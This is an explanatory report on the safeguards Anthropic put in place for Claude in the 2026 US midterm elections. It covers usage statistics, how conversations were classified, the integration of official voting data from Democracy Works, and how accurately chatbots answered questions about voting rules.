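# Anthropic's election safeguards for Claude in the 2026 US midterms

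## What Anthropic announced before the 2026 midterms

Anthropic is a US company that develops the AI model Claude. People use Claude for writing, programming, research and everyday questions, including some about politics and voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), a post dated 14 October, explains how the company prepared Claude for the 3 November elections.

According to the post, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Anthropic also planned two features for voters. If someone asked where to vote or what identification to bring, Claude would answer for that person's state using data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that compiles voting information from election offices. On election night and afterward, Claude would fetch the latest official tally, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will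 Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

The rest of the announcement was about Claude's conduct. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 99% on the company's own test of political evenhandedness, which it defines as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and rigor. It also reported better detection of election misuse, such as deceptive campaigning, and stronger protection against cyberattacks on election infrastructure and campaigns. Anthropic had worked with outside groups on misuse. *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026), from the Denver radio station 630 KHOW, names two of them: the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism, and the McCain Institute, a nonprofit affiliated with Arizona State University.

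### The vote, and why its rules trip up chatbots

On 3 November voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Most states also elected a governor, and ballots also covered state legislators, judges and local measures. Someone who goes to the wrong polling place or misses a deadline can lose their vote on everything on the ballot.

It is not clear how many people ask chatbots such questions. About half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). But those searches cover much more than elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for ISD, estimates that only a small share of voters knowingly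 consult chatbots about politics. It also puts the share of Americans who read AI-written summaries above their search results at 60%, so many people probably see AI answers about voting without looking for them.

States run US elections, counties and towns carry them out, and no national office sets the details of voting. The country has about 10,000 election jurisdictions. Each publishes its information differently, according to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026). A chatbot therefore has to find the rule that applies in the voter's jurisdiction this year.

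In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues put voters' questions about ten states to six AI models, in English and Spanish. One question concerned Arizona, where a voter whose signature on a mail ballot does not match the one on file may "cure" it by confirming after Election Day that the ballot is theirs. The state used to allow five business days for this in elections with a federal office on the ballot, but a temporary law covering 2024 to 2026 changed that to five calendar days. Five of the six models gave the old deadline. In 2026 that would have been Tuesday 10 November, but the actual deadline was Sunday 8 November, so a voter who trusted the chatbot could have arrived on Monday, too late to cure the ballot.

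In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope cannot by itself disqualify a mail ballot, but every model gave a warning, in at least one of the two languages, that it could. Minnesota's legislature had changed the witness rule for absentee ballots. Since 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or over may be a witness, but models still gave the old requirement of a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. In Ohio, what a voter who has moved and missed the address-change deadline should do depends on which polling place they go to and how the state treats provisional ballots. The models reduced this to simple instructions that were wrong.

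Nearly all the models missed the Arizona deadline in the same way, so the ISD researchers blamed a lack of current, easily found data more than any one model. Outdated PDFs and county web pages still list old rules, and a model that searches the web will find those too. The researchers picked the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the errors come from harder cases than most states would present. If missing data is the cause, a maintained feed of official data is a sensible remedy, and that was the main new measure in the October post.

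### Claude.ai, the developer interface and other basics

The election features appear in Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. Other companies also build products on Claude through the developer interface, or API, which lets their software send text to the model and get an answer back. Amazon and Google offer Claude to their cloud customers too. A voter who talks to Claude inside another company's product may see none of the election features.

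This distinction matters when reading tests of Claude, because researchers like to use the developer interface, where a program can send hundreds of questions in an afternoon. De la Fuente and colleagues questioned Claude this way, and they caution that the developer interface may not have the same instructions, filters and election safeguards as the consumer product. Their results are good evidence about the underlying model but weaker evidence about what a voter would have read on Claude.ai.

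A model's knowledge cutoff is the date on which its training data ends. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that when France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, the model then in use could not give the new election dates because its training data ended in April of that year. Anthropic can address this by having the model tell users about its cutoff or by supplying newer information, for instance by letting Claude search the web.

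After the French election, Anthropic took the first course and wrote the cutoff date into Claude's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message in every conversation. On Claude.ai, the system prompt also includes instructions on political neutrality. Anthropic can change a system prompt quickly, without retraining the model, but the change applies only to the product that uses that prompt. Companies building on the developer interface write their own.

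Anthropic has used classifiers, which are automated systems that sort text into categories, for two different purposes in elections. One is to recognize when a user is asking about voting, so that the app can show a link to an official source. If the classifier misses the question, the voter doesn't see the link. The other purpose is to flag conversations that may break the company's rules. Missing a violation lets abuse through, and a false alarm can put an innocent user under suspicion.

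Democracy Works, which supplies the voting data, has run the Voting Information Project since 2018. State and local election officials, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Google founded the project in 2008 to give voters official polling places and ballot details, and more than 40 states take part, according to Democracy Works' *Voting Information Project*. Voters can look up registration, deadlines and polling places on TurboVote, the nonprofit's public tool. The organization also sells or supplies its data to technology companies. When Democracy Works (2026) announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, it said its data covered every upcoming election, from federal contests to school boards, in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. Voters in smaller places may find gaps for their local races.

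The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, disputes the nonprofit's neutrality in *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*. It objects that the group has taken money from Open Society, the philanthropy of the liberal billionaire George Soros, and from Pierre Omidyar, another liberal donor. It is fair to want to know who funds a group that two large AI companies now rely on. But the funding is not evidence that the group gives out wrong polling places, and anyone can compare an address or a deadline with the election office's own page.

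### From a link to an answer, 2024 to April 2026

Anthropic first handled voting questions by referring users to other sources. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), published on 16 February, announced a pop-up offering to take US users who asked for voting information to TurboVote. The company explained that it did not train Claude often enough to keep up with particular elections, and that language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements as confidently as true ones. Because such errors were unacceptable on this subject, Anthropic preferred to guide people away from Claude. Democracy Works (2024) confirmed the partnership four days later. In May, after Claude became available in Europe, a second pop-up began directing EU users to the European Parliament's elections site.

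By 8 October 2024, four weeks before the presidential election, the pop-up was running and the cutoff date was in the system prompt. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) also records that the rules at that point prohibited any use of Claude to promote a candidate, a party or an issue. That first cycle ended with a review in December.

Anthropic's next major statement, *An update on our election safeguards* (24 April 2026), describes a fuller set of measures than in 2024. Claude.ai would again show an election notice, now a banner instead of a pop-up, with a link to TurboVote, and Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections later in the year. Claude could now use web search to find news from after its knowledge cutoff. The company tested each new model for political bias before launch, ran classifiers to detect violations, and had a threat intelligence team to investigate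 coordinated abuse. Its rules now prohibited deceptive campaigns, and its tests treated requests for ordinary campaign material as legitimate, although the 2024 policy would have ruled them out.

In April, Claude could therefore answer a voting question from the open web, with a banner offering a more dependable source. Democracy Works argues that people who have read an AI summary rarely click through to its sources, and that each further click loses some of them. If that holds for chatbots, many voters will read Claude's answer and ignore the banner, so the quality of the answer matters most. Democracy Works has a commercial and institutional interest in this argument because it supplies the data that would go into such answers, but the reasoning is plausible, and the October change follows it.

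### What October added, and what was still a promise

The table lists the April measures beside the October ones. The last column shows each new item's status on the day of the October post.

| | In place by 24 April 2026 | New on 14 October 2026 | Status on 14 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage figures | Review of use in the 2024 election | Count from a sample of 250,000 US conversations | Complete |
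| Voting logistics | Banner linking to TurboVote; web search | Democracy Works data inside Claude's answers | Promised for later in October |
| Election results | Web search | Retrieval of the latest official tally | Promised for election night |
| Political evenhandedness | Training, system prompt and a published test | New test score | Complete |
| Misuse | Usage rules, classifiers, threat intelligence team | Stronger detection and cyber protections | Running, by Anthropic's account |
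| Outside groups | Three organizations reviewing how Claude handles free expression | ISD and the McCain Institute, on misuse | Under way |

The two changes that an ordinary voter would notice were not yet available. Several states close registration about four weeks before an election, and their deadlines had passed before Anthropic published the post. Early voting had also begun in many places. State-specific answers arriving in the second half of October could still help people find a polling place or check which identification to bring, which were the questions the announcement stressed.

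The October feature came too late for the primaries earlier in the year. De la Fuente and colleagues criticize AI companies in general for arranging such partnerships in the run-up to big national elections, which leaves primaries, local contests and off-year votes less well served. This criticism fits the October feature well but the banner less so, since TurboVote covers other elections too.

ISD, listed in the table, helped Anthropic with misuse. In September, a month before the announcement, it had also published the critical study of chatbot accuracy, which included a Claude model among the six it tested. This suggests that working with the company did not keep ISD from publishing unflattering findings, but the connection still matters to readers who want a wholly independent judgment of the safeguards.

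Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on 3 December, a month after the vote, reports that more people used Claude during these midterms than during any earlier US election. On Election Day, the share of conversations about politics was well above the level reported in the October post. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters have less information. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse had remained rare.

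## Measuring how often people ask Claude about politics

Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week to learn how people used Claude for politics. EconoTimes reports that the company drew them at random from US consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 21 and 27 September 2026, about six weeks before the election. All the conversations in the sample were from the US, so the percentages convert directly into counts.

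The sample leaves out Claude's other uses, such as requests a campaign consultant might make through software built on the developer interface.

### How Claude labels the conversations

Anthropic studied a quarter of a million conversations using a tool called Anthropic Insights, in which Claude reads the conversations and the researchers see only totals and general descriptions. There were too many conversations for staff to read, and users would probably have objected if they had tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool under its earlier name.

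A researcher writes questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in the sample. If a question has a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, the tool just counts the answers. Ordinary software can fill in some other details, such as the number of messages.

When a researcher asks an open question, such as what task the user is working on, Claude writes a short answer for each conversation. The tool turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then groups the answers. It gives each group a center, assigns each answer to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude then reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about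 $49.

To protect privacy, Claude is instructed to leave personal details out of its answers and summaries. The tool also drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that Anthropic planned to release, and failed.

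Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. When Oxford researchers used the tool, Anthropic withheld all the results for one question because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

The tool recognizes topics well. Tamkin and colleagues had it sort 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. In a manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. These tests give good reason to trust the tool's count of conversations about elections, but weaker reason to trust a count of rule violations, because deciding whether a request breaks a rule is a different task from naming its topic.

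Anthropic also warns, in its appendix, against using the open groups to measure how common a harm is. The instructions for writing descriptions favor naming harmful behavior clearly, so the tool flags some harmless conversations. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A conversation about a recipe and then a ballot measure may be counted under cooking. Anthropic recommends questions with fixed answers for such measurements, which avoid this problem. The October percentages probably come from such questions, since the smallest category is so rare that the tool would probably drop it as a group.

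### The percentages as counts

In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the October post's 5.75% for politics comes to about 14,375 conversations, and its 0.51% for elections comes to about 1,275. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or 25 conversations, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, or 5.

Random sampling introduces little error into the two larger figures, so any serious error in them would come from the definitions or the labels. The 95% confidence interval is about 5.66% to 5.84% for political conversations and about 0.48% to 0.54% for election conversations. An interval calculated this way would contain the true value in 95 of 100 random samples from the same week.

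The figure for voting advice is less certain. According to EconoTimes, 0.01% was the upper end of Anthropic's 95% interval for that category. If so, 25 is the upper limit, and the sample probably contained closer to 15 such requests.

Chance strongly affects a count as small as 5. If Anthropic found 5 violations, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 12, or 0.0006% to 0.005% of conversations. Finding 10 violations in a second sample would be weak evidence that misuse had doubled, because two samples from an unchanged population often differ by that much. One busy user could also account for all 5 violations.

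Labeling errors could matter even more. Suppose that 5 of the 250,000 conversations broke the rules and a classifier caught them all, but also wrongly flagged 1 in every 10,000 innocent conversations. With about 25 false alarms, Anthropic would count about 30 violations and report a rate about six times too high.

Anthropic reported only about 5, so its method must have had a lower false-alarm rate than that. But even at 1 false alarm in 50,000 conversations, all five could be innocent. Working in stages can reduce false alarms. If the classifier checks only the 1,275 election conversations for violations, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably produce none. Tamkin and colleagues describe a similar process that Anthropic used before the 2024 election. Claude picked out conversations about US politics and voting, the tool grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups and looked more closely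 at suspicious ones.

A classifier can also miss violations. When Tamkin and colleagues examined Anthropic's safety classifiers in 2024, they found that the classifiers had flagged only 60% of one group of conversations seeking extreme sexual and violent fiction. If an election classifier caught violations at that rate, there would be about 8 real violations for every 5 detected. Those older classifiers were looking for different material, so this is only a rough idea of the possible error. The October figure is good evidence that obvious violations were rare on Claude.ai that week, but it is too imprecise to track changes in misuse.

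### An outside analysis of Claude's political use

Outside researchers can examine some of Claude's political use. Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a data set that gives the share of Claude conversations on each of nearly 1,200 detailed topics, by month and by state. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, such as an explanation or a document.

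*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), published in August by the newsletter Free Systems, uses this data for April and May. The topic "politics and public record" made up about 0.5% of US conversations, ranking 66th of 189 broader topics. It was level with home furnishing and far behind homework and business operations, which each made up more than 3.5%.

Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation, compared with less than a fifth of conversations on other subjects. More than 20% of the political conversations produced an analysis or a summary, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. But in about half of the requests about government filings, Claude prepared a document or took some action.

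The analysis also uses the primary calendar to estimate how much an election raises political use. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and eight of them had enough political conversations to appear in the data for both April and May. In those eight states, the political share rose from about 0.4% to 0.5%.

A national event could have caused that rise, so the analysis compares the eight states with 22 others whose primaries came later. The share barely changed in those 22 states. Subtracting their change from the change in the eight gives the estimated effect of the primaries, an increase of about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 20%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that political use would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the primaries.

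Because one unusual state could distort a result based on only eight states, the Free Systems analysis includes several checks. Conversations about geopolitics, personal finance and news writing did not rise in the same way. Of 210 topics, only two rose more in the primary states than politics did. If the primaries had made no difference, the chance of politics ranking in the top three would be about 1.4%. Leaving out the states with June primaries hardly changed the estimate.

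The true effect may be larger than 20%. Google searches for "primary election" were already climbing in the eight states in April, so some voters had probably begun asking Claude about the primaries that month, which would shrink the measured rise from April to May. The checks make it likely that the primaries raised political use, but the size of the increase is less certain. The data also cannot separate questions about candidates from other political questions.

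### Why one count is ten times the other

Anthropic's October post found politics in 5.75% of US conversations, and the Economic Index found it in about 0.5%. Both can be right because the October post counts any conversation that touches on politics, public policy or social issues, while the Index sorts conversations by main topic.

If a student asks for help with an essay on immigration law, the conversation belongs in the October count because it touches on public policy, but the Index may list it under homework. A shop owner who asks how a new tariff will affect prices is also discussing public policy, but the Index may list that conversation under business operations. Anthropic's broad category includes following the news, policy research and navigating government services. The Index has separate topics for some of these, including geopolitics and news.

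The two counts also cover different months and slightly different products. The Index combines ordinary chats with conversations in Cowork, an Anthropic product for handing office tasks to Claude. These differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The broad figure is better for estimating how often politics comes up at all, and the narrow one for estimating how often people come to Claude mainly for politics.

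The 0.5% in the Index and the 0.51% in the October post are close by coincidence. The Index figure covers politics in general in spring, and the October figure covers elections and voting in September.

The two sources give similar figures for advice, although they also measure it differently. In the Index, advice accounts for 0.015% of all conversations (3% of 0.5%). In the October sample, at most about 0.01% of conversations asked for a voting recommendation. The Index classifier labels advice Claude produced on any political matter, while the October figure counts these requests whether or not Claude gave a recommendation. If Claude declined to name a candidate, the request could still be in the October count but would probably not appear as advice in the Index.

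### From 2024 to Election Day 2026

In its review of the 2024 elections, Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across its products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. Anthropic reported that on Election Day 2026, about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting.

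| Period | Conversations covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 overall | All products, including the developer interface | Election-related | Under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the November 2024 election | All products, including the developer interface | Election-related | Just over 1% |
| April and May 2026 | US chats and Cowork | Mainly about politics | About 0.5% |
| 21–27 September 2026 | US consumer chats on Claude.ai | Touching on politics | 5.75% |
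| 21–27 September 2026 | US consumer chats on Claude.ai | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| 3 November 2026 | US conversations on Claude.ai | Touching on politics | About 10% |
| 3 November 2026 | US conversations on Claude.ai | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

The 2024 and 2026 figures in the table were measured differently, so they don't show that election use grew fivefold in two years. The 2024 figures are not limited to the United States, and they include the developer interface, where companies run many automated requests unrelated to voting. Both differences probably lower the 2024 election share. The 2024 peak is also an average over several weeks, while the 2026 peak is a single day, and interest in an election is highest on election day.

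The meaning of "election-related" has probably changed too. In about two-thirds of the election-related conversations in 2024, users asked Claude to explain political systems, policies and current events, or to analyze political data. In 2026, some of those conversations might count as political but not election-related. Anthropic also reported that less than 1% of conversations on Claude.ai alone touched on election topics in 2024. That figure is a better comparison for the 2026 numbers, but it doesn't show Election Day separately.

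The rise between September and November 2026 is easier to interpret because both posts describe US conversations on Claude.ai and use similar categories. The share of conversations about elections or voting grew about tenfold, from 0.51% to more than 5%, while the broader political share less than doubled. If the political total includes election conversations, other political subjects made up about 5.2% of all conversations in September and a little under 5% on Election Day, so nearly all of the increase came from people asking about the election.

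The Free Systems analysis had predicted a rise. Oregon had the highest turnout of the May primary states, with about 37% of adults voting, and the largest increase in political conversations. Midterm turnout is usually a little higher than that, so the analysis suggested that politics might reach about 0.7% of Claude conversations nationally in the fall. The share did rise, but Anthropic's Election Day figure cannot confirm the 0.7% estimate, because it covers one day and counts every conversation that touched on politics.

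### What Americans told pollsters

Usage data covers one company's product. Surveys can cover all of them, but they depend on people remembering and describing what they did.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from 24 to 28 September, almost the same week as Anthropic's sample. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%), find out how to register (10%) or decide whom to vote for (10%). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

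A Pew Research Center survey three weeks later found a much lower figure. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Most of this group had looked for information about candidates or issues. Pew surveyed 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. AP-NORC counted people who only planned to use AI, and some of them may never have done so. It also asked about AI in general, which could include AI summaries above search results, while Pew asked about chatbots. Pew's number is the better estimate of how many people were already consulting chatbots about the election. About half of adults use chatbots, so 8% of adults is roughly one in six chatbot users.

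Both surveys count people, while Anthropic's data counts conversations, and that difference alone can produce a large gap in the results. One adult in ten had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for, but at most about one Claude conversation in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. Someone who asks Claude for help with code, recipes and email all year and asks about the election once would count fully in a survey but would barely affect the share of conversations.

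A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users. With 0.51% of conversations about elections, about 10% of users would have at least one such conversation in a week if a typical user had 20 conversations and election questions were spread evenly among users. The real proportion is probably lower, since people interested in politics tend to ask several questions.

Estimates also depend on when the data is collected and how survey questions are worded. Anthropic's September sample missed people who waited until their ballot arrived to ask Claude about the election. A voter who asks Claude where two candidates stand on housing and then chooses one may tell a pollster that AI helped them decide, even though they never asked for a recommendation.

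### What a small share can show about influence

A small percentage can still be a large number of conversations. In a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, about 4.3% of US adults said they had used Claude in the past week. That is more than 11 million people. If each had five conversations a week, then at the September rates, there would be about 280,000 election conversations, up to 5,500 requests for voting advice, and about 1,100 requests that broke the election rules each week. Five is an illustrative assumption, and the true totals could be several times higher or lower.

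The Free Systems analysis makes a similar point with Facebook, whose executives used to stress that political content was only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still thought Facebook could affect elections, because it reached so many users and political posts could provoke strong feelings. The comparison helps more in judging scale than influence, because Facebook chose what to show its users, while people who discuss politics with Claude have usually raised the subject themselves. Anthropic argued in 2024 that one-to-one conversations are also less likely than social media feeds to spread material widely.

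People often ask about things they have not made up their minds about. A commenter on the Free Systems analysis suggested that information might therefore change voters' preferences more when they seek it out than when someone shows it to them. This is plausible, especially in local races, where voters may know little about the candidates. A few hundred votes can decide those races. But the usage data does not show whether the suggestion is true.

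Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool analyzes conversations and has no record of what people do afterward. Researchers can use it to count how many users asked about a candidate, but not to learn how many changed their vote or whether they would have found the same information elsewhere. To measure these effects, researchers would need to follow voters over time, ideally in an experiment that randomly assigned some of them to use a chatbot.

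The share of rule-breaking conversations is an even worse measure of harm, because one conversation can produce a false story that thousands of people read. A coordinated campaign can also spread its requests across many accounts so that each one seems ordinary. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the abuse became visible only when the tool grouped them.

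## Giving voters current and official information

A voter in Alabama might ask Claude, "What ID do I need to vote?" Alabama requires photo identification at the polls, and a voter without it may have to cast a provisional ballot and prove their identity later. Claude could answer from its training data, a web search or Democracy Works' data, and Claude.ai could also show a banner linking to TurboVote. Any of these could give the voter the right answer, but they are prone to different errors, some much easier to notice than others.

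### Answering from memory

Without a search or a data feed, Claude has only what it learned in training. Its training data probably included many pages about Alabama's ID rule, but those pages came from different years and appeared alongside the rules of 49 other states, some of which accept a utility bill or a bank statement. If Claude mixed up the rules, a voter could arrive at an Alabama polling place with the wrong document.

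The voter would probably not notice the mistake. The main warning sign is an answer without a link to a source. Asking Claude for a link helps only if the voter opens it, since language models sometimes invent sources.

Claude's training data predated the announcement of France's 2024 snap election, and Anthropic recognized that Claude's answers could confuse people. President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly on 9 June, three weeks before the first round of voting. The next legislative election had not been due until 2027.

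Anthropic added the cutoff date to the system prompt and also put it in the election banner, where users could see it even if Claude didn't mention it. The company illustrated the improvement with an answer from Claude Opus before the change and one from a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after it. The newer model might have handled the question better anyway, so the example doesn't show how much the new instructions helped.

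Knowing its cutoff date helps Claude most when someone asks about an event missing from its training data. It helps less when a rule has changed, because Claude still has an old answer that seems complete. If Alabama stopped accepting one type of ID after the cutoff, Claude couldn't tell from a voter's question that its answer was out of date. Claude could add a general warning that rules change, but the voter would still have to look up the current rule.

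### Searching the web

Web search can fill this gap, but only if the user has it switched on and Claude uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic tested how often Claude searched when asked about the midterms. It wrote more than 200 questions covering candidates, voting procedures, polling, election dates and key races, and worded each one three ways, making more than 600 prompts. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%.

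If the total was 600, Opus 4.7 didn't search on about 48 prompts and Sonnet 4.6 didn't on about 30. Some of those prompts may not have needed a search, since a model can explain from memory how long a senator's term lasts. If Opus 4.7 failed to search on all three wordings of 16 questions, its problem was with those subjects. Missing one wording each of 48 questions would instead suggest sensitivity to phrasing, which a voter could often get around by rewording the question.

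The difference between the two models could be due to chance. The three wordings of each question are likely to succeed or fail together, so the test is closer to 200 independent trials than to 600. With 200 trials, each percentage has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points.

Anthropic's published examples are questions about who is running in the 2026 midterms. Each mentions the year, which strongly suggests that the answer requires recent information. "What ID do I need to vote?" has no date and sounds like a question about a settled rule, so Claude might search for it less often than the overall figures suggest.

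Anthropic concluded from the test that people asking about the midterms are consistently directed to current information, but the test measured only whether Claude searched, not whether its answer was right. Claude could search and still use an old county web page, use a page about another state, or misread the correct page. Opus 4.7 searched for about 552 of 600 prompts. If one in ten of those searches led to a wrong answer, it would give about 55 wrong answers, more than the roughly 48 prompts it didn't search for.

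States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found in two rounds of tests that leading AI platforms did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. Voters can check for this problem because answers based on a search normally include links. For the Alabama question, a voter can look for a link to the secretary of state's site and check that the page describes the current rule. If the answer links to a news story from 2022 instead, the voter has reason to keep looking.

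### The banner to TurboVote

The election banner sends voters to another site, so it doesn't depend on Claude getting the answer right. Anthropic's April post says the banner appears when users ask about registration, polling locations, election dates or ballot information. The list doesn't mention identification, so an Alabama voter who asks what to bring to the polls can't count on seeing the banner, though it may well appear because the question is closely related.

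The voter also wouldn't know if Claude.ai had failed to show the banner. If the banner does appear, it doesn't correct the text beside it. A voter could read that a utility bill is enough, see a link to a trusted organization, and assume that someone had checked the answer.

TurboVote has become more useful since Anthropic first linked to it. According to Anthropic, by October 2024 it listed all the candidates in federal and state elections and ballot propositions. But the voter still has to leave the conversation and find the ID rule on TurboVote.

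### Putting official data in the answer

The October feature was meant to spare voters that extra step. Democracy Works says AI companies can use its data to answer questions directly, link to a page such as TurboVote, or do both. Anthropic planned to do both. Claude would give the ID rule in its answer, and the banner would remain for voters who wanted to register or look something up.

Democracy Works supplies the data through its Elections API, a service that other companies' software can query. According to its developer documentation, the software sends a private key identifying the customer and a two-letter state code. For the Alabama voter, the code is "al," and the service returns a record of the state's rules. This record includes ID rules because they usually stay the same from one election to the next. Each election has a separate record with its dates and deadlines.

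Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* recommends that chatbots ask for the user's state before answering almost any election question, because the software can't request the right record without it.

The documentation includes a sample record for Alabama, which shows how many answers a question about ID can have. Democracy Works labels its sample data as fictional, so voters can't rely on it to prepare for an election.

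| What the voter is doing | What the sample Alabama record lists |
|---|---|
| Voting in person | Photo ID, such as a driver's license, US passport or tribal ID |
| Voting by mail | ID required, with no list of accepted documents |
| Registering by mail | Alabama license or ID card number, or the last four digits of a Social Security number |
| Voting for the first time after registering by mail | Photo ID, or a document such as a utility bill or bank statement, under federal law |

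A voter asking what ID they need probably wants the first row. If Claude used the last row instead, it would recommend a document that doesn't meet the state's photo requirement, even though every word came from the official data.

Claude could also choose the right row but leave out an important detail. In the sample record, a driver's license is valid for voting for up to 60 days after it expires, so "Bring your driver's license" would mislead someone whose license expired three months ago. The record also has instructions for voters with no ID, who might stay home if they didn't know they could still vote. They can cast a provisional ballot and take their ID to the county board of registrars by 5 p.m. on the Friday after the election, or cast a regular ballot if two election officials recognize them and sign a sworn statement.

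For this reason, Democracy Works advises developers not to let AI tools paraphrase or summarize its data, and not to show users the raw record without explanation. The best answer for the Alabama voter would quote the rule and add only enough context to make it clear. That answer would be longer than a typical chatbot reply to a simple question, and a company that wants short answers will be tempted to trim it.

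The feature also works only if Claude recognizes that a question calls for the data. Someone who asks "How do I vote?" needs to hear about ID even though they didn't ask about it. Democracy Works warns that if a chatbot doesn't mention ID, the voter may assume they don't need any.

Software often saves data to avoid requesting it again, but Democracy Works cautions partners against doing this for long periods. A saved record could become wrong overnight if a court changed a rule. Each sample record includes the time of its last update, which software can use to spot old information, but a voter reading the answer might never see it.

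The Elections API returns a link to a page where people can see the source of the data and report problems, according to Democracy Works' *Elections API*. That link is the most useful thing for a voter to look for in Claude's answer, because without it the voter can't easily tell whether the answer came from the API's data or from memory.

TurboVote uses the same data, so it isn't an independent check on this kind of answer. If Democracy Works had the Alabama rule wrong, Claude and TurboVote would probably both repeat the mistake. A voter can check the answer with the state or county election office.

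### How Democracy Works collects and checks its data

Before each year begins, Democracy Works makes a calendar of the elections it knows about in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and it adds others as local governments schedule them. Researchers fill in the voting instructions closer to each election to account for new laws, court cases and administrative changes. Democracy Works' *Our Research* describes this process in detail.

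The researchers start with state and local election websites, and call or email officials. For some local elections, they have to look through council meeting minutes. If officials haven't confirmed a date or deadline, the researchers may calculate it from state law. This gives voters an answer sooner, but the answer is more likely to be wrong, because officials may interpret the law differently or a court may change it.

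Democracy Works also uses LegiScan to track bills in every state legislature, and Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of US politics, for information on candidates and ballot measures. A Google service helps match elections to the areas where they take place. Each area has a standard identifier, which software can use to work out which elections apply to a voter. A voter in Pittsburgh, for instance, needs the records for Pennsylvania, Allegheny County and the city.

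Democracy Works staff compare several official sources where they can, then check dates, deadlines and rules in two rounds. State election offices help review the information for statewide and federal elections. Information for city and county elections doesn't get this review, although it is often harder to find. People do all the research and writing, and Democracy Works states in *Transforming Election Data into Actionable Voting Guidance* that it doesn't use generative AI for either.

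This process is much more careful than a chatbot's quick web search, and it should catch many of the outdated rules that cause AI models to make mistakes. But *Our Research* gives no error rate, so outsiders would have to compare the records with official sources to learn how well the checks work.

Democracy Works supported more than 3,300 elections in 2025, according to its *We Powered Democracy in 2025*, but it acknowledges that it can't cover every election in the country. One of its descriptions sets the minimum size for a jurisdiction at 5,000 people and another sets it at 5,000 voters, so a town of 6,000 people could meet the first minimum but not the second.

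These gaps matter little for the Alabama voter's question, because the ID rule applies throughout the state. Someone in a town of 800 is more likely to have trouble if they ask when the town will elect its next mayor.

### When the feature arrived and how people used it

The new answers had not yet reached US users of Claude.ai on 17 October, when EconoTimes reported that the feature was expected later that month. The launch was therefore planned for the last two and a half weeks before the election, but the exact day is unclear. ChatGPT had data from the same supplier by 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

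The data comes in English and Spanish. If a Spanish entry is missing, the service returns an empty field, and the software has to translate the English text or find the answer elsewhere. Claude can translate into many other languages, but a voter who asks in Vietnamese would depend on Claude's wording of the rule, and a translation, like a summary, can lose a detail such as the 60-day limit.

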